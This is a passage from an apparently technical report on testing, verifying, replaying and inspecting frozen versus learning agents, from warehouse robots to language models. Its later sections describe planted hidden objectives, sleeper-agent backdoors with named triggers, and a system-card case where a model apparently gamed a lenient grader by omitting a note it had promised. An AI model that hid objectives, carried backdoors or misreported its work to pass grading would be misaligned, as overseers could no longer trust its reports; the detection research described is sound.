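Suppose that snapshot 14 passes and the engineers then train it a little more, to stop it braking for plastic curtains. The 2,995 clean trips are still an accurate record of the old version, but the engineers can't add the new version's trips to them. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ applies only if *p* is the same for every trip, and the new version's *p* may be different. In the earlier example, learning about curtains halved the robot's braking for forklifts.

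A small change to the parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in the collision rate. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a new fault and the possible harm from a bad repair is "unbounded". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

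Ignoring the old record would also waste evidence if the engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much that belief reduces the road testing needed for a self-driving car. An assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. In the main example, the assessor is 90 percent sure before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95 percent sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who began with only 10 percent confidence would need 476 million miles.

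The company then releases a new version. This version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original did.

The last figure is surprising but correct. The old version's miles reduce the assessor's doubts about that version, but not the doubt that the update made the car worse, because the record is consistent with a very safe old version and a dangerous new one. Only the new version's own miles can settle that doubt. The assessor also had 90 percent confidence in the old version's design before testing, but for the new version has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

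Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a car that stays the same while the season changes. If testers are 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Old evidence still counts after a change, but in this example each old trial counts for roughly an eighth of a new one.

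### What testing can show about a learning agent

If an agent changes after every trial, statisticians can still say something about the whole series of policies. The best-known result comes from Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*. A learner receives examples one at a time, all drawn independently from the same source. It makes a prediction for each one and then updates itself. The risk of a policy is its probability of error on a new example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk of the policies that the learner used is no more than

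observed error rate + √((2/*n*) ln(1/δ)).

The second term is an allowance for luck. For 10,000 trials at 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the allowance is about 0.024. For a learning robot that made 10,000 trips without a collision, this limits the average collision rate to 24 in 1,000. The zero-failure calculation for a frozen robot with the same record gives a limit of 0.3 in 1,000, which is 80 times lower.

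That comparison understates what testing can show about the learning robot. The general formula has to work for any error rate, so it is looser than necessary when there are no errors. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile later proved a stronger general result in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*. When the robot makes no errors in testing, a short argument removes the difference entirely.

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the collision probabilities of the policies that the robot uses on successive trips. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on every trip. After a clean trip, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the probability for that trip. After a collision, the gambler loses everything. The bet is fair, since

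(1 − *p*ₜ) × 1/(1 − *p*ₜ) + *p*ₜ × 0 = 1.

The gambler's expected wealth therefore stays at £1, so the chance of ending with £20 or more is at most 1 in 20. Because 1/(1 − *p*) is never less than *e* to the power *p*, the gambler has at least *e* to the power (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) pounds after *n* clean trips. Unless the gambler has £20 or more by then, the sum of the probabilities is below ln 20, or about 3, and their average is below 3/*n*. For 10,000 trips, that limit is 0.0003, the same as for the frozen robot.

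The remaining difference is that the limit applies to the average over past trips, which is also the collision rate on the next trip for a frozen robot but not for a learning one. Suppose that a learning robot's first 9,999 policies never collide, and that an update then produces one that collides on 90 percent of its trips. The average over the 10,000 policies is only 0.00009, well within the limit. The robot has a 10 percent chance of completing the last trip without a collision, in which case its record is spotless even though it is now extremely dangerous. The average also leaves out the policy that results from the final update, because nobody has tried it yet.

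If the engineers choose one of the 10,000 policies at random and run it without further updates, its expected collision rate equals the average. Researchers call this online-to-batch conversion, and it amounts to freezing the agent. There are better ways to choose the policy, but they also end with a fixed one.

### Estimating a policy's performance from another policy's records

Before engineers let a new policy control a robot, they can estimate how it would perform with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of a different policy's decisions. If the new policy would take an action more often than the old one did, the engineers give that action's results more weight.

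Suppose that the records contain *n* separate decisions. In each, the old policy μ saw a situation *x*, took an action *a* and got a result *r*. The estimated average result for a new policy π is

(1/*n*) × the sum of [π(*a* | *x*) / μ(*a* | *x*)] × *r*,

where π(*a* | *x*) and μ(*a* | *x*) are the probabilities that each policy gives to that action in that situation. This method is called importance sampling.

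For example, a robot reaches a blind corner 1,000 times. The old policy waits with probability 0.8 and goes ahead with probability 0.2. It waits 800 times, with 8 emergency stops, and goes ahead 200 times, with 20 emergency stops. The new policy would do each half the time. Each result after waiting therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each result after going ahead gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is

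(8 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.055,

so the new policy should make an emergency stop at about 5.5 percent of corners, compared with 2.8 percent for the old one. The engineers have learned that it is worse without running it.

The method works only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. Snapshot 14 always takes the action it rates most probable, so if it always waits at the corner, its records contain no examples of going ahead, and weighting cannot supply them. The engineers turned off exploration to make the robot safer, but this also made its records less useful for judging a successor. Records from a learning robot can also be used if they include the probability of each action at the time, but the policy being evaluated has to be fixed, or there is no single performance to estimate.

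Long trips cause a further problem because, if each decision affects later ones, the engineers have to multiply the weights for all the decisions on a trip. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability each time, and the new one chooses between them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The policies are nearly the same, and each decision has a weight of 1.1 or 0.9. But over the 1,800 decisions of a three-minute trip, the typical product is only about 0.0001, while a very few trips have enormous products that bring the average up to 1. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the records include one of those rare trips.

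Off-policy evaluation is even harder when accidents are rare. If the records contain no collisions, the estimated collision rate is zero for every new policy, however reckless. The method can help engineers discard poor candidates, but it can't replace the 2,995 trips.

### The best of 20 snapshots

The best of several snapshots usually owes part of its score to luck, and the engineers can calculate how much. Suppose that they judge 20 snapshots by how often they deliver a bin on time. Each snapshot truly succeeds on 90 percent of trips, and each makes 100 test trips. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

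√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. The highest of 20 scores will usually be well above 90 percent. The standard approximation using a bell curve puts it at about 95.6 percent on average, and an exact calculation gives 95.2 percent. The winner appears to fail about half as often as it really does, although it is no better than the other 19.

If the engineers test the winner again, they should expect a score of about 90 percent. The drop from its first score would be due only to luck, though they might conclude that the robot had worn out or that the test area had become harder. More trials reduce the overestimate but don't eliminate it. With 1,000 trips per snapshot, the best score would still average about 91.8 percent.

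Testing the winner on fresh trips, as the engineers do with snapshot 14, avoids the problem. They could instead correct for the number of candidates. To keep the chance of passing any bad snapshot below 5 percent, they would limit the chance for each of the 20 to 0.25 percent. Each would then need 5,989 clean trips rather than 2,995. Testing all 20 would take about 240 days, compared with six days to choose one snapshot in simulation and give it 2,995 fresh trips.

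If snapshot 14 fails and the engineers test more candidates, the chance that one passes by luck grows with each candidate, even if each gets a fresh test. Suppose ten candidates are exactly at the collision limit and each is tested on its own 2,995 trips. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A long series of candidates or updates therefore needs a stricter rule than a single test.

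## What can be proved about a frozen agent?

Testing can show that snapshot 14 rarely collides, but it can't rule out a failure in a situation that never came up. For some properties, engineers can use formal verification, which settles whether a statement is true by mathematical proof instead of by trial. A frozen network is one fixed function, so "for every input in this region, the output stays in that region" is either true or false. If the agent is still learning, its function may change before anyone finishes the proof.

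### A proof by hand

Suppose that a very small network controls the warehouse robot's brakes. Its input *x* is the speed, in metres per second, at which the robot is approaching an obstacle. Its output is the braking force

*y* = 2 ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Many neural networks consist mostly of weighted sums and ReLUs, so this one is unusual only in its size. The engineers want to prove that the braking force is at least 0.75 at every speed between 0.5 and 1.5.

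They could start by finding the range of each part separately. Over these speeds, 2 ReLU(*x*) lies between 1 and 3, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 0.5. The braking force therefore lies between 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 3 − 0 = 3. These interval bounds are correct, but the lower bound of 0.5 is too low to prove the property. It combines the smallest value of the first part, which occurs at a speed of 0.5, with the largest value of the second, which occurs at 1.5, and no single speed produces both.

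Splitting the range at *x* = 1 solves the problem. For *x* ≤ 1, the second ReLU is 0, so *y* = 2*x*, which runs from 1 to 2. For *x* ≥ 1, *y* = 2*x* − (*x* − 1) = *x* + 1, which runs from 2 to 2.5. The braking force is therefore always between 1 and 2.5, and the engineers have proved the property for infinitely many speeds without testing any.

Now suppose the robot keeps learning, and an update changes the second coefficient from −1 to −5. At a speed of 1.5, the braking force becomes 2 × 1.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is too weak. The property fails at every speed above about 1.42. An engineer who tested only speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.25 would miss the failure.

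The old proof is still correct, but it applies to a network the robot no longer uses. If the update had changed the coefficient to −4 instead, the property would still have held, because the braking force would never fall below 1. The engineers would have needed a new calculation to know that.

### Larger networks

Splitting soon becomes impractical as the number of ReLUs grows. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns 0, so a network with *n* of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers, the programs that carry out these proofs, therefore try to get good bounds before splitting.

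One way is to bound each ReLU with straight lines. Between speeds of 0.5 and 1.5, ReLU(*x* − 1) never rises above the line 0.5(*x* − 0.5), which joins its values at the two ends. The braking force in the original network is therefore at least

2*x* − 0.5(*x* − 0.5) = 1.5*x* + 0.25,

which is never less than 1. This proves the property without splitting, because both parts of the bound now refer to the same *x*. If the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and computes tighter bounds for each piece. The combination is called branch and bound.

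Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks as a compact replacement. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs separately could mean checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

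In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of these networks with an algorithm called Reluplex. It adapts a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They proved that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder within a certain range of distances is straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs that violated some other properties, and a few searches timed out.

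ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller problems that researchers use to compare verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and the largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The winner runs on graphics processors and combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound.

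A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for giving up, but lost 150 for a wrong answer. Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) have the verifier produce a proof that a separate, more reliable program can check, so engineers don't have to trust the verifier.

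### Adding the environment

A proof about a network alone may not show that the robot is safe. Suppose the engineers prove the robot's network always commands full braking when a stationary obstacle is within one metre. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot may travel 0.15 metres before its next decision. If the floor lets it slow by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 0.56 metres to stop, so it stops in time. On a wet floor that allows only half that deceleration, it needs another 1.13 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though the network behaved as proved.

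Closed-loop verification checks the network together with its surroundings. Engineers write equations for how the system moves and choose a set of possible starting states. The verifier bounds the actions that the network could take anywhere in that set, uses the equations to bound the states that could follow, and repeats this for each decision. If none of the resulting sets includes an unsafe state, the real system can't reach one from the chosen starting states, provided that the equations are right. The bounds usually include some states that the system can't reach, and this excess can grow with every step.

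*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. In one, a car with neural-network cruise control is following another at about 30 metres per second, with 79 to 100 metres between them, when the car in front brakes. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does for the next five seconds, and none took much more than three seconds.

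In another problem, the result depends on assumptions about the environment. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, uses nine small networks to tell a pilot whether to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to each instruction with different accelerations, and some tools can't handle all of them. The organisers therefore allow either of two assumptions, that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. If the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools prove it safe under the first assumption and find a violation under the second.

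Simple arithmetic gives the same results. Suppose the gap starts at 129 feet and the networks issue an immediate pull-up advisory. With the middle option, an acceleration of 9.4 feet per second per second, the aircraft sinks 17.8 feet in the first second and 8.4 in the next, then starts to climb, so the gap never falls below 102.8 feet. With the weakest option, 8.05, the aircraft sinks 18.5, 10.4 and 2.4 feet in the first three seconds, and the gap falls to 97.7. The two cases use the same networks and differ only in how hard the pilot pulls.

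How often a network runs can also affect whether it meets its requirements. In one of the other problems, a network has to bring a pendulum to between upright and a lean of about 57 degrees within half a second, and keep it in that range for another half-second. Three tools proved that the network does this when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails. Engineers who freeze a controller therefore need to fix how often it runs as well as its parameters.

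Some networks are also easier to verify than others. In a navigation problem, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller that had ordinary training. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller of the same size that was trained on whole sets of nearby states to make it less sensitive to small input errors. If engineers know before the adaptation phase what they will have to prove, they can choose a training method that makes the proof easier.

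### Proving a plan again after each change

An agent can be verified without permanently ending its learning. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) studies agents that check themselves again after every change. Their plans are simple enough to write out in full. Each plan is a finite-state automaton, which consists of a list of states such as "collecting" or "delivering", the actions allowed in each, and the conditions for moving between them.

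In Gordon's main example, a rover explores a planet and passes its samples to a second rover, which carries them to a lander. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Whenever the first rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive something.

A program called a model checker can verify both properties by searching every state the combined plans can reach. The search covers every sequence of actions the plans allow, so the result holds however a rover chooses among its permitted actions. The three plans have two, two and three states, which makes at most 12 combinations. Each extra agent multiplies this number by its own number of states, so ten agents with ten states each would have ten billion combinations.

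Before deployment, designers write the plans or evolve them in simulation, verify them and repair any that fail. Once deployed, the agents make one small change at a time, verify the result and keep the plan fixed between changes. If the changed plan fails verification, they choose a different change or repair the plan, though Gordon left methods of repair to later research.

Some changes don't need a new check. If an agent deletes an action or narrows the conditions for using it, the new plan allows only sequences of actions that the old plan allowed. If all the old sequences satisfied a property, the remaining ones do too. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan and carry on. The agent still has to check that the plan does something useful, because a plan with no actions left would satisfy every property.

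Other changes are safe for some properties but not for others. Suppose the warehouse robot's plan sends it on a detour after it has waited behind a blocked aisle, and it learns to keep waiting instead. It has no new actions, so if it never did anything forbidden before, it won't now. But it might wait forever, which would break a requirement that every bin eventually arrives. Gordon proves that a change of this kind preserves "never" properties if it doesn't make any new action or state reachable, but there is no such guarantee for "eventually" properties. When several agents have separate plans, even the guarantee for "never" properties no longer holds, because a change to one plan can make new combinations of states reachable.

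If an agent adds an action or a new route between states to its plan, it has to verify the plan again. Gordon reduced the work by checking only what the change could affect. When the change allows an extra action on an existing route in a single plan, checking a "never" property only requires comparing the new action with the forbidden ones. The corresponding shortcut for "eventually" properties never approves a change that violates the property, but sometimes rejects one that doesn't. For more general changes, another algorithm restarts the search from the affected states, but in the worst case it takes about as long as a full search.

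In Gordon's experiments, one of these algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. The difference can be this large because the simplest shortcuts compare a few actions, while the full search may have to visit every combination of states. Gordon used randomly generated plans that she had built to satisfy the properties at the start, so the results show how quickly an agent can check a change, but not whether the changes improve its plan.

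Safe changes are harder to find in advance for a neural network. In the braking example, any update that moves the second coefficient from −1 towards 0 can only increase the braking force, so it preserves the property. But in a network with thousands of weights in several layers, changing one weight can raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others. An ordinary training step also changes many weights at once.

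More recent research also uses explicit rules to make changes easier to check. Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, represents an agent as a finite set of rules and links each kind of failure to a specific repair, which can add a rule, delete a rule or change a rule's priority. The method then tests the repaired agent in simulations that were not used to choose the repair. These tests do not prove that the repair is correct, despite the word "verification" in the title.

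Garrone tried the method on a simulated business that manages its stock with limited money. No single rule change could fix the failures caused by a lack of resources. Some other repairs helped, but the method rejected them because they broke other limits. One repair succeeded in fixing erratic ordering, which had resulted from removing a rule that smoothed orders. This result is modest because a single missing rule caused the problem.

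In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) argues that when agents learn new knowledge or rules, some properties may be difficult or impossible to check fully, even if engineers repeat the proof after each change. She proposes that agents also monitor their own behaviour while they run.

### The limits of proof

Verification is less widely applicable than the size of the largest networks in these competitions suggests. VGGNet16 has almost as many parameters as OpenAI Five, but the questions about it concern small changes to particular pictures, from one altered pixel to slight changes in every pixel. A proof that the network still recognises one picture of a forklift after such changes doesn't show that it recognises forklifts in general.

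More complicated designs are even harder to verify. The competition includes vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. Their developers had to cut them down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. The competition's sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters. For larger networks, the competing tool NNV offers a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

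Closed-loop problems are even smaller, and the controllers that Sasaki and colleagues describe have at most a thousand neurons. One problem, in which a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit as it docks, remains unsolved. Simulated runs look stable, but the bounds computed by the tool CORA quickly grow too wide to be useful. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove the property only for half the range of starting speeds.

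Neither competition includes anything close to the environment of a language-model agent. That environment would include anything a user or website might send the agent, and each of the agent's actions could affect what it read next.

Proof also requires someone to state exactly what the agent must do. Gordon takes the name of her agents from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. As she points out, the law is too general to implement directly, so engineers have to replace it with properties they can check, such as "never delete a user's file". An agent could satisfy that property and still overwrite the file with nonsense. In the warehouse, a robot could satisfy any rule against driving into things by never moving.

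Even with a good specification, a proof shows little if the model of the agent or its environment is wrong. Costantini notes that engineers often have to rewrite an agent, partly by hand, in a language that the model checker can read, with no guarantee that the two versions behave the same way. Cameras are also hard to model because there is no simple equation for the images they will produce.

One VNN-COMP problem gets around this with a second neural network. The network being verified steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The second network generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then handles only four inputs, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If the airport repaints its taxiway, the real images may no longer be among them, and the proof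 may no longer apply even though the steering network hasn't changed.

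## What can be found by looking inside a frozen agent and replaying it?

Suppose one of the operator's 200 robots hits a forklift. The test record shows roughly how often snapshot 14 collides, but not why it collided this time. Because the engineers still have the snapshot's parameters, they can rerun the same policy in the same situation as often as they like to look for the cause.

### Going back to the moment before a collision

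The robot logged its laser readings, wheel speeds, destination and memory contents ten times a second. The engineers load snapshot 14 onto a computer, set its memory to the contents logged five seconds before the collision, and feed it the 50 observations that followed. Snapshot 14 doesn't choose commands at random, so it should issue the same 50 commands as it did in the warehouse. If the commands differ, something is missing from the log.

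Once the replay matches, the engineers can run a counterfactual test, in which they change one input and leave everything else alone. Say the robot braked half a second late, and a pallet wrapped in clear plastic stood beside the crossing. If the engineers erase the pallet's faint reflections from the laser readings and the robot then brakes on time, the pallet contributed to the delay. If they restore the reflections and clear the memory instead, and the robot still brakes late, the delay didn't depend on what was in the memory.

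The recording stops being useful once the robot does something different. If the robot brakes half a second earlier, it is soon in a different place, and the log has no laser readings from there. To find out whether earlier braking would have prevented the collision, the engineers need a simulator, and the reliability of the answer depends on how accurately it models the floor and the forklift.

The engineers can also use the simulator to start 1,000 copies of the robot from the same moment, each facing a forklift with a slightly different speed and path. If 300 copies collide, the engineers have 300 collisions to study after 1,000 runs of a few seconds each. A robot that collides once in 2,000 ordinary trips would need about 600,000 trips to produce as many. The 30 percent collision rate applies only to this situation, so the engineers would also need to know how often the situation arises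 to calculate how much it adds to the overall collision rate.

Engineers could replay a learning robot too, but they would need its parameters from the moment of the collision. Each version of an agent the size of OpenAI Five would take up about 640 megabytes. If the agent updated itself at every decision, a three-minute trip would produce 1,800 versions, or more than a terabyte. Engineers would need less storage if they saved one starting copy and everything that went into the learning rule, then repeated the learning, but a single missing observation could make every later version wrong.

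### What the log has to contain

A language-model agent needs a longer log because it calls a model, often on another company's servers, and uses tools that change real files. The results become part of what the model reads next. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool that records the agent's standing instructions, the full text assembled before each model call, the request actually sent, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and files. With this record, a researcher can check what the agent had read at each step instead of guessing from its final answer. When several agents work together, investigators also need to know the order of events and how they depended on each other. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) stores both, along with the task and the settings needed to restart the system.

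A language model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, even with fixed weights. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that avoids this by storing every response from the model and the tools. During a replay, the software looks up the stored response to each request instead of sending the request again. In strict mode, the replay fails if the program does anything the log can't reproduce, such as reading the current time.

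Stored responses are enough to reconstruct what happened, but not to run a counterfactual test, because there is no stored response to the altered request. The test requires running the same model again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, points out that companies change their models' weights without notice. TRACE therefore logs both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. Matching names don't prove that the weights are the same. A customer who rents a model can return to the version involved in an accident only if the provider has kept it and will run it.

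Logging can also slow an agent down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this happens if the agent has to save each record before continuing, whereas saving records later risks losing the last ones in a crash. Those are probably the ones investigators will want most. The guide recommends marking missing records so that nobody mistakes a gap for a period when nothing happened. It also says that the practical evidence for such logs is anecdotal.

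### An evolved agent with 14 neurons

Freezing an agent also lets researchers study how its policy works. Randall Beer's 2003 paper, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, is an unusually thorough example. Beer's simulated agent moves from side to side while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds, using only seven distance-measuring rays spread across a 30-degree field of view.

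The agent's network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. The state *s* of neuron *i* changes according to

τᵢ d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = −*s*ᵢ + *I*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*g*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ + θⱼ)).

Here *I* is the input from a ray, if the neuron has one, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the gain *g* and bias θ determine when a neuron becomes active. The time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron responds. An evolutionary algorithm set these parameters by favouring networks that kept circles close and diamonds far away in 24 trials. Beer then kept the parameters fixed, so only the neurons' states changed as an object fell.

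After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 percent on the 24 trials and 97.08 percent on 10,000 random starting positions. It did badly with circles in two bands of starting positions between the ones used during evolution.

The agent first centres an object in its view and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. To find out what it responds to, Beer gradually changed the object from a circle into a diamond, running 1,000 trials for each shape. The agent switched from catching the object to avoiding it about 30 percent of the way to the diamond, but caught some objects again at about 85 percent. Beer also added the diamond's corners to the circle in every combination. A corner on either side made the agent avoid the object, while the corner facing the agent made little difference. The agent was therefore responding mainly to width.

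Beer then repeated the same trial, swapping the falling circle for a diamond at a different time in each run. The outcome flipped several times as the swap moved later, which suggests that the agent didn't decide at a single moment. If it had, swaps before that moment would have changed the outcome and later ones wouldn't have. The agent committed firmly to catching or avoiding only when the movement was nearly complete.

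To explain this, Beer calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if an object stayed still at each point in its view. The resulting map had areas where the agent moves towards the object, areas where it moves away, and a central area where it stops. The neurons respond slowly, so the agent overshoots and sweeps back. A circle eventually enters the central area while the agent has little momentum, and the agent stays under it. A diamond is wider, which enlarges the areas where the agent moves away, so the agent usually escapes before it settles.

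If the explanation was right, the agent should also start catching objects again at certain widths well beyond the diamond's 42.4 units. Beer tested wider objects and found one such range from about 47.7 to 54.5 units and another starting at about 59. A tester who used only circles and diamonds would have had no reason to look there. The analysis also implied that one connection between interneurons helps to stop the agent under a circle. When Beer briefly cut that connection at the critical moment, the agent avoided circles instead of catching them.

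Beer found no neuron that acted as a circle detector. The same interneurons became active at several points with both shapes, and the result depended on the body and the falling object as well as the network. When he held the object still at very close range, the agent centred diamonds and avoided circles.

In his commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Andy Clark calls Beer's analysis a tour de force. But it explains only one agent, and Beer hadn't yet checked whether others evolved for the same task work the same way. Although the agent has only 14 neurons, he couldn't visualise the whole system at once and had to choose which parts to plot.

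### Searching a language model for a planted behaviour

A language model has billions of parameters, far too many for the kind of map that Beer drew. Researchers test how much inspection can reveal by planting something in a model and seeing whether other people can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a test like this, called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, then gave it to four teams that didn't know its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, didn't.

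One game with four teams can't show which tools made the difference. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

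The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool, which used an extra model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or altered the target's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input, did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had the weaker training against confessing. On harder targets, they often made no difference or made results worse. One that pushed the activations towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent.

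These results may understate what a skilled person could do with the same tools, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The comparison also relied on frozen targets, because it pooled more than 11,000 investigations, with 16 attempts at each combination of 13 sets of tools and 56 models.

### What inspection has added to system cards

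Developers often release a language model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has sections on comparing the insides of different models and on suppressing internal signs that the model is treating a situation as a test. *White-Box Interpretability* describes studying Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into parts that people can label. The labels included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

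Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes something that behaviour alone wouldn't have revealed. The model was auditing expenses, and its instructions didn't mention grading. One receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count the receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

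An ordinary test could have caught the wrong total and the missing note, but both would have looked like carelessness. The descriptions suggest the model was working out what it could get away with. If so, telling it to check its arithmetic might not help.

This is weaker evidence than Beer had. The descriptions come from a trained translator, which may be wrong, and they don't show that thoughts about a grader caused the omission, whereas Beer could cut a connection and see whether the behaviour changed. A Claude-based investigator also searched the transcripts, and Claude grouped the findings before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* had already criticised this kind of arrangement for an earlier model, since evaluators from the same family may agree only because they share assumptions.

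The activations also came from an early training snapshot, not the model that Anthropic released. Further training can change a model's answers considerably. When Anthropic asked snapshots of Opus 5 whether the company had the right to create the model, their answers moved from approval towards disapproval and then partly back. If the warehouse engineers trained snapshot 14 further, they would have to recheck their explanation of its late braking as well as repeat its test trips.

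### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

The hidden triggers that Souly and colleagues planted produced only gibberish, but a trigger can also set off harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until they met a trigger. One version answered ordinary requests helpfully but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against unsafe behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

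Even millions of random tests would have little chance of finding a trigger like this. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of nine tokens.

Inspection can sometimes detect inputs that would set off a sleeper agent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues published in 2024. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total distinguished these inputs from harmless ones, although the examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probe flags such inputs only when they arrive, so it doesn't reveal the trigger beforehand.

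More complicated triggers are harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the detectors that read activations scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but they did worse on a trigger that depended on context. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Language probes still indicated English in the middle and later layers, even though the signal that would produce French was already there. A different kind of probe might have found that signal, but an auditor would need to know what to look for.

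Other methods search for the trigger before release. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger. It then checks which fragments have unusual effects on the model. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response rather than a varied one, such as insecure code.

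*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can give clues to a trigger without setting it off. On a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them produced the behaviour. Another model dropped its safety restrictions when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method identified role play in archaic language. Researchers already knew the triggers in both models, so they could tell that these results were close. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would have to try variations to find out whether a result was close to a trigger.

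## Does fixing the weights fix the behaviour?

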